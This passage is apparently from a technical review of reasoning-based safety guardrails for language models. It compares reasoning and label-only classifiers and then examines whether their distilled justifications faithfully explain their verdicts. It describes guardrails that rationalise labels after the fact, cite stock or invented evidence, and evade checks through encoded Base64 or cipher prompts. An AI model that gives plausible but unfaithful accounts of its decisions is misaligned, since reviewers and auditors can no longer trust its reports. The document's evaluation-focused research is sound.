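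They also claim that students trained on reasoning need less data. A student trained on 5,000 examples scored 84.2 on the standard tests, as good as one trained on the full dataset. One trained on 500 examples for 50 passes scored 82.8. With the usual five passes, students trained on random sets of 500 averaged 74.6, below the untuned base model's 77.4.

These results show that a few thousand examples with reasoning are enough, but they don't show that the reasoning is responsible, because the paper reports no label-only student trained on the small sets. Wen and colleagues trained students with and without reasoning on sets of several sizes, and they describe only a slight lead for ThinkGuard at 3,000 and 6,000 examples.

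### Comparisons in which reasoning did not help

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* tests reason-first training by removing the reasoning from GuardReasoner's training records. With Llama-3.2-1B (1.24 billion parameters) as the base model, students trained with reasoning had a mean F1 of 81.35 for judging prompts, replies and refusals, and those trained without it had 81.42, averaged over three runs. On T5-base, a smaller model with a different design, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. The paper treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only, because that model may have particular trouble generating a verdict after a long text.

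The paper's own guardrail, LeanGuard, is an encoder with 395 million parameters that outputs only labels. (It is unrelated to LEANGUARD, the policy checker for agents.) It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the released GuardReasoner-1B and 82.50 for GuardReasoner-3B. With a quarter of the training data it scored 81.43, so label-only students can also do well with less data. But LeanGuard also has a newer base model and a different architecture, so its lead only shows that a small label-only model can be good enough.

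The experiment on Llama-3.2-1B has limits too. Both kinds of student made a single pass through the data, and training changed only small sets of added weights, called adapters, leaving the rest of the model fixed. That may be too little training for a model to learn to write useful reasoning. A model this small may also reason poorly however long it trains. The paper extends its conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but at that size it compares GuardReasoner-3B with LeanGuard and has no label-only student on the same base model.

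The loss is another possible explanation, since long reasoning can outweigh the label in it. The table averages label F1 for Islam and colleagues' student models over nine combinations of three training sets and three test sets.

| What the student writes | Ordinary averaging | Component-wise averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Label and evidence phrases | 78.3 | not tested |
| The same, after a single line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
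| The same, after arguing both sides (ARBITER) | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, reasoning lowered label F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. The full ARBITER design beat the student without reasoning in eight of nine, by 1.5 points on average. But if component-wise averaging also added 1.5 points to the short output, ARBITER's reasoning would have no average advantage.

#### Guardrails that also read images

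Na (2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) asks the same question about guardrails that read text and images. Na trained ResponseGuard, a label-only model with 2 billion parameters, on the training examples of the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guardrail GuardReasoner-VL, with the reasoning removed. ResponseGuard had a slightly higher F1 for judging replies (77.31, against 76.56 for GuardReasoner-VL) but a lower one for judging prompts (75.91 against 78.71).

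Most of the gap on prompts came from images. The two guardrails scored within a point of each other on text prompts (77.76 and 78.74), but on a set of harmful images ResponseGuard scored 65.52 and GuardReasoner-VL 70.93. Na suspects the cause is the image encoders, which stayed frozen when both guardrails were trained, rather than ResponseGuard's lack of reasoning. That shared weakness could explain why both do poorly on images, but not why one does better. The two also differ in size, base model and training objective, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

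### When only 1% of safe items may be flagged

An operator whose users are mostly harmless may insist on very few false alarms. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* sets each guardrail's threshold so that it flags 1% of safe items, then measures recall. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items, and the reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%.

If those rates held for 1,000 prompts of which 71 were toxic, as in ToxicChat, each guardrail would wrongly flag about nine harmless prompts. LeanGuard would catch about 32 of the toxic ones, and the reasoning guardrail would catch about seven.

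The likely cause is that, after generating a justification for a verdict, a guardrail gives that verdict a probability close to 100%. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were practically 0 or 1. With scores like these, the threshold can't separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

This result depends on the choice of score, and averaging over several runs might rank the items better. Label-first guardrails may avoid the problem. ThinkGuard's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 79.1 over its four test sets, compared with 76.8 for the label-only version. LeanGuard and the reasoning guardrail also have different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap in recall.

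### What could explain the conflicting results

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much each test differs from the training data. ThinkGuard improved on two datasets it hadn't trained on but lost F1 on the one it had. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, reasoning raised F1 from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation test set, but F1 fell from 88.5 to 88.2 on prompts from WildGuardMix, the training source. At least five of LeanGuard's 13 test sets come from datasets that also supplied its training examples, so an average over all 13 could hide a benefit on unfamiliar data. ARBITER's results fit this explanation less well, since its advantage over the student without reasoning was about the same on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

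The LeanGuard experiments also can't detect any improvement in harm categories, because none of their guardrails outputs a category. ThinkGuard's average F1 per category on BeaverTails was 76.4, compared with 75.4 for the label-only version, although its overall F1 was lower. The gain is small, but scoring only the labels would have missed it. Explanation-first training lowered the same average to 69.3, so a badly placed justification may hurt categorization more than a well-placed one helps.

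The standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. A single number per item, taken from LeanGuard's internal vectors, ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. The paper predicts that reasoning will help more when a policy has several steps, combines rules or requires looking something up. For example, the router company's policy might be to answer the wifi prompt only if the user mentions permission and doesn't ask how to hide the connection. A guardrail would then have to check two conditions, and writing them out could help.

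But reasoning doesn't necessarily give a guardrail an advantage on a harder test. *TRACE* includes prompts in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which a guardrail has to decode before it can judge them. GPTSafeGuard, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model from OpenAI, had an F1 of 87.0 on the whole prompt set but 15.2 on these prompts. PolyGuard-8B, which writes no explanation, fell from 91.2 to 4.6.

Prior tuning may also affect how much reasoning helps. When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, without training it, its average F1 rose 6.8 points, from 64.4 to 71.2, while critiques added only 2.5 points to a tuned Llama Guard 3. A student tuned on thousands of labelled examples may already have learned most of what the reasoning would teach it.

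### Scoring the category separately

A score that combines labels and categories can hide which of the two a guardrail gets wrong. Suppose two guardrails judge 50 safe and 50 unsafe items. Guardrail A labels 45 of each correctly but picks the right category for only 36 of the unsafe ones. Guardrail B labels 41 safe and 40 unsafe items correctly and picks the right category for all 40 of those unsafe items. If an unsafe item counts as correct only when both its label and category are right, both guardrails score 81 out of 100.

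| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy, as Wen and colleagues count it | 81% | 81% |
| Label accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| Category accuracy on the unsafe items it flagged | 80% | 100% |
| Correct label and category, as a share of all unsafe items | 72% | 80% |

An operator who only blocks items should prefer A, while one who sends self-harm prompts to a helpline might prefer B. The combined score also puts guardrails that return categories at a disadvantage. WildGuard doesn't return categories, so its 80.6% accuracy on BeaverTails required only correct labels. Comparing that figure with ThinkGuard's 81.2% therefore understates ThinkGuard's relative performance.

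Measuring category accuracy only on flagged items also has a flaw, because each guardrail is tested on a different set. A guardrail that flags only blatant cases is tested on items whose categories are easy to identify. If the guardrail outputs its label before the category, the developer can avoid this by entering "unsafe" as the label for all 50 unsafe items and letting the model continue with the category.

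#### Items with several harms

If the gold categories for the wifi prompt are unauthorised access and privacy, and a guardrail returns only unauthorised access, exact matching would give it no credit even though it got one of the two right. Scoring each category as a separate yes-or-no question, with its own F1, is more informative. This answer would then count as a true positive for unauthorised access and a false negative for privacy.

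Macro F1 and micro F1 are two common ways to combine results across categories. Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Micro F1 is calculated from the total hits, misses and false alarms across all categories, so common categories dominate. If a common category has 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms (F1 90), and a rare one has 3 hits, 7 misses and 7 false alarms (F1 30), macro F1 is 60 and micro F1 is about 85. Wen and colleagues use macro F1 for BeaverTails, where an item can belong to several categories. An operator should also look at the separate scores, because they can't tell from an average of 60 which category is failing.

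Islam and colleagues report ARBITER's F1 by category, from 86.6 for social stereotypes to 100 for toxic language. These scores measure how well ARBITER labels prompts of each type. They don't show whether it can tell the types apart, because it doesn't output categories.

If a teacher model chose the gold categories, a high score shows only teacher agreement.

### How well current guardrails identify categories

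*TRACE* compares 18 guardrails on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, using nine risk categories. The table covers the six guardrails that can use a user-supplied list of categories. These six come from four model families.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Label F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSafeGuard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 62.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 53.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.2 | 52.6 |
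| NemotronGuard | 8 billion | 86.0 | 27.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 16.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 83.5 | 7.7 |

PolyGuard-8B had the best label F1 of all 18 guardrails but the second-worst category F1 of these six. It caught 90.4% of the unsafe prompts, so missed prompts can't explain the low category score. It may have applied the categories poorly because they differed from those in its training data. Some *TRACE* categories also overlap. A prompt about breaking into a network could count as "Cybersecurity" or as "Crimes and Illegal Activities", so some of the errors may be defensible choices.

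The larger YuFeng-XGuard model has over ten times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored less than a point higher on categories. GPTSafeGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, the two families with the best category scores, are also the only two of the four that output explanations for their verdicts. This is at most weak evidence that justifications help with categories, because the families also differ in base model and training data. To test whether they help, a developer could train PolyGuard's base model on the same labels and categories with and without justifications, then score both students' category predictions on a list of categories that neither was trained on.

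## How a distilled justification can misreport the student's decision

Suppose every training prompt with the word "kill" asks how to hurt a person. A student could learn to label such prompts "unsafe" from that word alone. It also learns to imitate the teacher's sentences about intent, such as "The user intends to end someone's life". Every training loss is low, because the student's label matches the gold label, its sentence matches the teacher's, and the evidence phrase "kill someone" occurs in the prompt. But the sentence is false as an explanation of the student's decision, because intent played no part in the label.

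The student's output on "How do I kill someone?" would look correct, but the student also returns "unsafe" for the process prompt, "How do I kill a computer process?", which contains "kill" but no harmful intent. To justify that label, it may write that the user intends to end a life, which is plainly wrong, or that the user wants to stop a program, which is right but contradicts the label. Or it may write "This request seeks instructions for causing harm", which a busy reviewer might let through.

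Trained guardrails seldom fail this crudely. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested ARBITER's successor, LR-GUARD, on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts, and ARBITER flagged 4.8%. Developers know to test for shortcuts based on "kill" and "bomb", but one based on "wifi" would be harder to find because nobody would think to look for it.

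### The teacher argued for a label it already had

A teacher given the gold label writes a justification for it, regardless of which cues the student will later use to predict that label. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail using justifications from a teacher that was given a safety policy, the input and the gold decision. They warn that some of these justifications cite irrelevant rules, misinterpret the input or fail to support the decision.

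Weak reasons from the teacher can also train the student to ignore its own reasons. If the reason often has little to do with the answer, the student lowers its loss by predicting the answer directly from the question and treating the reason as a separate writing task. SCOTT, which tries to prevent this, reports that 42% of the 100 GPT-3 reasons examined added nothing to what the question already said.

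A developer can look for this in a label-first guardrail by forcing the label to "safe" and then to "unsafe" for the wifi prompt, and reading both justifications. If the student describes a house-sitter under "safe" and an intruder under "unsafe" with equal confidence, its justification depends more on the label than on the prompt. This shows that the student can rationalise either label, but not that it did so in any particular case.

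### The verdict came before the text

A label-first guardrail such as ThinkGuard generates the label before the justification, so the justification cannot have produced the label. SCOTT avoids this order and argues that a reason that cannot affect the decision is not guaranteed to be faithful.

A justification written after the label can't have influenced the label, but it could still be true. People sometimes explain a choice correctly after making it, and a language model writing its justification still has access to the internal states from which it produced the label.

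LR-GUARD shows how little we can infer about a decision from a justification that agrees with its label. It replaces ARBITER's written cases and comparison with 32 placeholder tokens and learns to use their internal states instead. It then returns the label and evidence phrases. If someone asks for the reasoning, a second set of trained weights reconstructs ARBITER-style text from those states, but this text never affects the decision.

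An annotator checked 100 of these reconstructions, half for safe prompts and half for unsafe ones. In 85% of them, the comparison supported LR-GUARD's label, even though it could not have influenced that label. Frequent agreement between text and label is therefore no evidence that the text produced the label.

The reconstructions also closely resemble ARBITER's own reasoning, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.83 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. This similarity measures teacher agreement, since LR-GUARD learned to reproduce what ARBITER, a different model, wrote about each prompt.

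Islam and colleagues also tested whether the placeholder states affect the decision by replacing them with states from another prompt. States from a prompt with the opposite gold label generally lowered the probability of the correct label, while states from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. The states therefore influence the decision. But the experiment didn't test the reconstructed sentences, so it can't show whether those sentences describe what the states contributed.

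### The reasoning came first but the verdict may have been settled

When a guardrail model writes its reasoning before its label, the reasoning can affect the label. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* argues that this rarely happens in guardrails like GuardReasoner. On this account, the model chooses a label from the prompt alone, writes reasoning to fit it, and then outputs the label. Training would encourage this, because the teacher wrote all its reasoning to support labels it already knew.

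The paper concludes from two measurements that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning is written. In the first, the guardrail generated its reasoning several times for each input, and a majority vote decided the verdict. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The researcher fitted the probe to the state at the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict.

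#### What re-sampling can and cannot show

The re-sampling result may also have occurred because the new reasoning was much the same as the old. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper five times will probably get 408 each time, even though the answer depends on the written steps. Likewise, if the guardrail's reasoning included the missing permission in every run, and this caused it to label the wifi prompt "unsafe", the verdict would never change.

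Re-sampling also doesn't measure the verdict that, according to the paper, comes before the reasoning. It compares only verdicts that follow different pieces of reasoning. To test whether reasoning changes the verdict, a researcher would also need the model's answer without any reasoning.

The 5.08% is also an average over all inputs, most of which are probably easy, so it doesn't establish the paper's inference that reasoning overturns a wrong first verdict at most about 5% of the time. Among 1,000 prompts, 5.08% is about 51 changed verdicts. If 100 of the first verdicts were wrong, those changes could correct about half of them. The re-sampling figure alone doesn't rule this out, though the paper's finding that reasoning didn't improve F1 makes it unlikely.

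#### What the probe can and cannot show

A probe can show that information is present in the model without showing that the model has reached a decision. For example, the word "kill" is available from the start, so a probe may classify a state that contains it as harmful even if later reasoning about computer processes would change the verdict.

The 0.67 figure is also hard to interpret. If it is an average over many inputs, it could stay flat while confidence rose on some and fell on others. If it is typical of single inputs, the probe is missing much of what determines the verdict, because the same paper reports that the reasoning guardrail's own scores cluster near 0 and 1.

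Neither of the paper's measurements involves editing the reasoning, which would be a stronger test. A researcher could keep the wifi prompt the same, change "with no sign that she agreed" to "and she gave the user the password" in the guardrail's reasoning, and let the guardrail continue to its label. If the label stayed "unsafe" with either wording, it would not depend on that part of the reasoning.

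#### Does reasoning add information?

The paper also makes a theoretical argument. Let X be the input, R the reasoning and Y the correct label. The guardrail generates R from X, so once X is known, R can tell us nothing further about Y:

I(Y; R | X) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is correct, and the paper itself calls it "almost definitional". The written steps for 17 × 24 add no information either, since the question already determines the answer, but most people need them.

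A harmful request in Base64 is a closer example. The encoded text determines the decoded text, yet the request might be much easier for a guardrail to judge after it writes the text out in plain English. The paper concedes that reasoning could make a decision easier to compute, but argues from the two measurements that it doesn't. The measurements are compatible with the verdict being settled before the reasoning, but they don't establish that it was. Even if they did, reasoning that restates a verdict could still describe its basis correctly.

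### The text contradicts the label

A contradiction between the justification and the label is easier to spot. *ConsisGuard* distinguishes two kinds. In "under-enforcement", the justification identifies a harm but the label is "safe", so the guardrail lets the item through. In "over-enforcement", the justification describes a harmless request but the label is "unsafe", as when the student correctly explains the process prompt and blocks it anyway. Both occurred in a student trained on teacher-written reasons. Labels were less accurate where the reasons were less consistent with the policy and the decision, so a contradiction is a warning that the label may be wrong.

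In the human evaluation of ARBITER, the written comparison supported the final label in about 85% of the 200 cases. Since the winner it names and the final label almost always match, nearly all the contradictions arose when ARBITER named a winner that its comparison didn't support.

The label also seems to have been right more often than the comparison, which matched the gold label about 80% of the time. On the full Aegis 2.0 test set, Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.5% of safe prompts and missed 14.0% of unsafe ones, so about 86% of its labels would be correct on a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe prompts. If the 200 prompts were typical, the label was right and the comparison wrong in roughly 10% of cases, and the reverse was true in roughly 5%. In the first group, ARBITER must have used something in the prompt that its comparison left out or got wrong.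 This makes the label more accurate, but the comparison will sometimes mislead a reader who relies on it to explain the label.

Some justifications are also unfaithful among the 85% where text and label agree. A cue such as "kill" could lead ARBITER to write a comparison that favours "unsafe" and, separately, to choose the label "unsafe".

#### Rewarding consistency

ConsisGuard tries to reduce contradictions in two stages. In the first, a judge model scores each of the teacher's reasons on whether it applies the policy correctly and whether the decision follows from it, and the developers discard low-scoring reasons. In the second, they identify the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for writing the reason and for choosing the label. They then train the student to keep the relation between the two sets of heads close to that found in highly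 consistent examples.

The second stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average consistency score on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39 out of 10, and its F1 from 81.1 to 81.6. The gains on replies were similar. But consistency and accuracy don't always rise together. When the developers used direct preference optimisation instead, the consistency score for prompts was higher (9.65) but F1 was lower (80.7).

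A more serious problem is that the judge can penalise a truthful justification. Its instructions are to deduct three points for marking an item harmful "only due to a single neutral word". Suppose a student flags the wifi prompt because of "wifi" and truthfully writes "Flagged because the prompt mentions wifi". It would lose three points, but it would lose none if it wrote the teacher's sentence about the neighbour's network instead. The rule sensibly discourages poor arguments in training data, but it can't distinguish a student that reasons well from one that has learned to state a good reason in place of the bad one it used.

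Wang and colleagues recognise part of this risk, noting that a model may learn to write plausible reasons while deciding through partly separate internal processes. They found that the heads for writing and for deciding were partly distinct. Their second stage addresses this more directly than a filter can, but it targets a pattern taken from examples the judge scored as consistent, and nobody knows whether those examples were faithful.

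### The text does not fit the prompt

Some justifications cite evidence that isn't in the input, such as "The user admits that she never gave permission". One cause is that the student has learned what kind of sentence goes with a label and fills in the details. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in a question-answering system, which often made up the missing details when the evidence it had selected didn't contain the answer.

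A justification can include an invented fact and still faithfully report why the student chose its label. For example, a reason-first student might write that the neighbour refused permission and then label the prompt "unsafe" because of what it had just written.

Other justifications support a different category from the one the student chose. A guardrail might assign the wifi prompt to "privacy" but write only about using a paid service for free, which is closer to theft. This can happen when the student learns one set of associations for the category and another for the text. To find such cases, a developer can hide the category, ask a second reader to choose one from the justification alone, and compare that choice with the student's.

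Stock phrases are harder to fault because they are usually true. "This request involves illegal activity" fits thousands of unsafe prompts, and a student that writes it often will keep its loss fairly low without using the details of any of them. A sign of a stock phrase is that it fits other prompts equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues shuffled their system's evidence among questions and tested the new pairs with a model that judges whether one text implies another. By that model's judgments, less than 1% of the shuffled evidence supported the answer it was now paired with. A guardrail developer could swap the justifications of two unsafe prompts in the same category and check whether each fits its new prompt. Checking whether each supports the label would reveal little, because almost any justification for one unsafe prompt supports the label "unsafe" for another.

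### Why a plausible reason is not yet an explanation

A justification can pass all of these checks and still be false of the student, as the sentence about the neighbour's wifi was. Wang (a third author of that name) explains why in general terms, in an essay on language models that explain human choices. The essay separates three claims: that a model can predict a decision, that it can produce a plausible rationale for it, and that it can explain it, which requires the account to match what actually shaped the decision. Accurate predictions support the first claim and convincing text supports the second, but the two together don't establish the third.

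According to the essay, anyone who claims to have an explanation should rule out simpler systems that would do equally well on the same evidence. Most of its examples have close counterparts among guardrails.

| Simpler system | Counterpart in a guardrail |
|---|---|
| A predictor followed by a narrator | A student that chooses a label and then writes text to fit it |
| A writer who knows the outcome | A student that imitates a teacher who had the gold label |
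| A narrator who repeats textbook theory | A student that recites the safety policy |
| A writer trained to please a judge | A student whose training rewarded reasons that a judge model scored highly |

Each of these systems could return accurate labels with convincing reasons that closely match the teacher's, so evidence of faithfulness has to be something they would fail to produce.

According to the essay, a justification should also make a specific claim. "The label depended on the owner's absence" is easier to test than a justification that mentions her absence, the missing permission and the law, because someone defending the second can claim it was right whichever of the three factors turns out to matter.

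One objection is that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for communication with users but calls it a weaker claim. That seems right for guardrails too, where it may satisfy a reviewer but not an auditor. Another objection is that people also invent reasons for their choices. Wang replies that psychologists treat such reports as data to check, so the comparison supports caution about models.

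The standard should be easier for guardrails to meet than for people. A developer can run the same guardrail on the wifi prompt with and without "while she's away", whereas a person can't make the same decision twice without remembering the first time.

### Training the label to follow the text

SCOTT tries to make a reason-first student rely on what it writes. It changes both the teacher's text and the student's training.

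The first change is contrastive decoding. The teacher receives the correct answer a*, and at each step the method also computes how likely each next token would be if the teacher had received a wrong answer a′ or none. It chooses the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)].

The second term favours words that the correct answer makes more likely. Suppose the teacher is explaining why the wifi prompt is unsafe and has written "The user wants to". The next word is "connect" with probability 50% given "unsafe" and 60% given "safe", so its score is −0.88. The word "sneak" has probabilities of 30% and 2%, so its score is 1.50. Contrastive decoding therefore chooses "sneak", where ordinary decoding would choose "connect".

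In SCOTT's tests, the teacher had 20 billion parameters and the questions required general knowledge. Three annotators judged 100 reasons from each method on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Teacher's method | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with no answer | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82% | 63% |

The improvement is substantial, but over a third of the best method's reasons still didn't support the answer, and the annotators' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.26). A reason can also become more specific without becoming correct. One contrastive reason was that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium, against a recommended daily intake of 2,400 milligrams. But 0.5 grams is only about a fifth of that intake, so on those numbers the pickles would be fine.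 For a guardrail, the method might encourage loaded words such as "sneak", which presuppose the intent the justification is supposed to establish.

The second change is counterfactual training. The teacher also writes a reason for a wrong answer, and the student learns to return that wrong answer when given the question and the reason. For the wifi prompt, the student would learn to answer "unsafe" after a reason about missing permission and "safe" after a reason about a house-sitter. Because the word "wifi" is in the prompt both times, the student can't use it to choose the label and has to rely on the reason.

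Both changes made the student's reasons more faithful on a simulation score, which measures how much the reasons help another model predict the student's answers, and accuracy stayed about the same. SCOTT also tested how much students relied on their reasons by randomly replacing half the words in each reason and having the student answer from the damaged version. A student trained on reasons written by people lost as little as 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so it was largely ignoring the reasons. Students trained on contrastive reasons lost more accuracy, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without the reason.

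This makes the label depend more on the justification, but the justification can still misreport what triggered the decision. A student could write "The user intends to end someone's life" because the input contains "kill", and then return "unsafe" because of that sentence. The justification would have caused the label without mentioning the word that led to both.

The SCOTT paper doesn't test guardrails, where tying the label closely to the explanation might also create a weakness. If an attacker can word a harmful request so that the student's explanation describes it as harmless, a student that follows its own explanation will let the request through.

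### Hiding the prompt from the model that decides

The "honest student" of Eisenstein and colleagues uses a stricter method. It answers questions about a passage in three steps.

1. It adds short notes to the passage without seeing the question, for example turning "The grieving goddess" into "The grieving goddess [Astarte]".
2. It reads the question and the annotated passage and selects a short piece of evidence.
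3. It answers from the question and the evidence alone, with no access to the rest of the passage.

The teacher, a 540-billion-parameter model, had no such restriction when it wrote the training examples, which is why the title calls it untrusted. The developers kept an example only if the teacher reached roughly the right answer twice, once from the whole passage and once from the evidence alone. The table gives F1 for the overlap between the student's answers and the correct ones on two sets of questions. QuoRef's questions often require working out whom a pronoun or description refers to.

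| What the answering step sees | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| The whole passage | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Selected evidence with notes | 91.7 | 74.5 |
| Selected evidence without notes | 91.7 | 58.9 |

Hiding the passage reduced performance only slightly when one sentence contained the answer, but much more when the answer depended on several sentences. On QuoRef, the notes recovered over half of the lost performance.

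The design guarantees that the rest of the passage can affect the answer only through the selected evidence, but not that the evidence is a quotation or that the answer follows from it. Over 90% of selections were exact copies from the annotated passage. The evidence implied the answer for 81% of SQuAD questions but only 64% of QuoRef questions, and in the rest the student may have guessed or used knowledge from its earlier training. To check for such knowledge, the developers replaced names in the SQuAD passages and answers with unrelated ones. F1 fell by only 3 to 4 points, so the student seems to have relied mainly on the text.

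The restricted student can also be used to check an unrestricted one. On SQuAD, the two gave the same answer to 87% of questions. The unrestricted student's F1 was 95.3 on those questions and 75.8 on the others. A guardrail operator could run one model on the whole prompt and another on the evidence phrases, and send prompts on which they disagree to a reviewer.

A guardrail built this way would expose some shortcuts. If the first model passed on only "kill" from the process prompt and the second returned "unsafe", a reviewer would see that the label depended on that one word. The wifi prompt would be harder, because the second model would get no sign of the missing permission without an added note.

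Guardrails also have a difficulty that question answering doesn't. ARBITER and LEG mark evidence only in unsafe prompts. If the selecting model did the same, the answering model could infer the label from whether it received any phrases, and the selecting model, which sees the whole prompt, would be making the decision. The developer could require phrases for every prompt, such as "kill a computer process" for the harmless one. The answering model would then have to classify the phrases themselves, but the selecting model could still classify the prompt first, on grounds the phrases don't show, and pass on only "kill" whenever its label was "unsafe".

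## Testing whether the justification matches the decision

A student that flags every prompt containing "wifi" can still return a justification about the neighbour's absence, and developers can't detect the shortcut from that justification alone. They can look for such mismatches with four tests, listed roughly from fewest to most resources required.

| Test | What it takes | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
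| Does the text support the label and category? | one reading by a person or a judge model | the output is consistent |
| Do the cited phrases occur in the input? | a text search | the guardrail did not invent them |
| Does the justification help someone predict the student's label? | two or three guesses per item | the text carries information about the label |
| Does the label change when the evidence changes? | several more runs of the guardrail | the label depended on that evidence |

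Only the last test bears directly on faithfulness. The easier tests are still worth running first, because a justification that contradicts its label or quotes words that aren't in the source text is already unfit to show to a reviewer.

### Does the text support the label and category?

A person or a judge model reads the output and decides whether the justification supports the verdict. It is safer to hide the label and category and ask which ones the justification supports, since readers who know the verdict may fill in missing steps.

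In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on student models that solve general reasoning problems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged whether each student's reasoning supported its own answer and whether it supported the correct answer. With ordinary distillation, the reasoning supported the student's own answer 74.2% of the time and the correct answer 59.3% of the time. The gap suggests that the student often gave reasoning that supported its wrong answers. The teacher's figures were 86.8% and 73.2%.

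Xie and colleagues call the first figure "faithfulness", but it measures consistency. It also depends on which model judges the reasoning. ChatGPT accepted 80.5% of the ordinary student's reasoning as support for its answer, and GPT-4 accepted 67.9%. A developer comparing two guardrails should therefore use the same judge for both and check some of its decisions by hand.

### Are the cited phrases in the input?

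LEG always passes this test because it marks words in the prompt. ARBITER writes out its phrases, so it can fail, although its instructions tell it to copy the exact words. For safe prompts, Islam and colleagues have ARBITER return the fixed phrase "safe prompt", which the search has to ignore.

The search should also ignore differences in capital letters and apostrophes, or it will reject valid phrases. Repeated words are harder to handle. In "How do I kill this process before I kill my flatmate?", a guardrail that cites "kill" passes, but a reader can't tell which one it refers to.

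Developers should report how many phrases they can't match to the prompt, because later tests may not cover those phrases. When Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER's faithfulness, they deleted only the phrases they could match, and they don't report how many they couldn't.

### Does the justification help someone predict the label?

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test in which an observer, either a person or a model, guesses the student's answer first from the input alone and then from the input and the explanation. If the explanation is informative about the student's behaviour, the second guess should be right more often.

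The difficulty is that an explanation can simply give the answer away. "This request is unsafe because it involves illegal activity" lets the observer read off the label without learning anything else. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. To control for it, the observer also guesses from the explanation alone, and an explanation counts as leaking if that guess is right. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

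LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking),

where G is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 80 of 100 justifications leak the label, and they raise the observer's accuracy on those items from 70% to 100%. The other 20 raise it from 50% to 55% on theirs. The average gain over all 100 items is 25 points, but the LAS is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5, because the small non-leaking group counts as much as the large leaking one.

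Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, measured LAS for students with 7 billion parameters on difficult reasoning tasks. The tasks are unrelated to safety, but guardrail developers use the same training methods.

| Model | ChatGPT as observer | GPT-4 as observer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
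| Student that reasons and then answers | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Student with separate label and rationale training | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.25 |

The student in the last row was trained with Hsieh and colleagues' method, which generates the answer and the reason in separate runs. The observers learned almost nothing about its answers from its reasons. It still averaged 43.4% accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar questions, compared with 38.8% for the other student. Training on reasons can evidently produce a student that gives decent answers and fluent reasons that have little to do with each other, so a developer who uses this method should be very reluctant to show the reasons to anyone.

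The score of 35.3 is harder to interpret. The formula Dai and colleagues print is the plain gain, with no adjustment for leakage, so some of the score may come from reasoning that states the answer just before the student repeats it.

An observer can usually guess a guardrail's label from the prompt alone. If those guesses are right 90% of the time, even a perfect justification can raise the observer's accuracy by only 10 points. The test is most informative on prompts where the guardrail does something unexpected, such as labelling the process prompt "unsafe". But "The prompt contains the word 'kill'" and "The user intends to end a life" would both help an observer predict that label, and at most one of them is the real reason, so an unfaithful justification can still get a high LAS.

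A harder version of the test would reveal more by having the observer read the justification for one prompt and then predict the label for a different one. After reading that the wifi prompt was unsafe because the user wants to use a neighbour's network while she is away, most people would predict "safe" for "How do I get onto my own wifi?" A student that flags the word "wifi" would return "unsafe", and the observer's wrong prediction would show that the justification didn't match how the student decides.

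LAS can also serve as a training target. Hase and colleagues optimised explanations to help an observer while penalising leakage, which can raise the score. A developer who does this needs a different test afterwards, because the student has been trained to do well on LAS.

### Does the label change when the evidence is removed?

If a guardrail relied on the phrases it cites, removing them should make it less confident. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which people marked the words that support each answer, includes measures based on this idea. Let p(x) be the probability of "unsafe" for a prompt x that the guardrail has flagged, and let E be the cited evidence. The two main measures are

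comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone).

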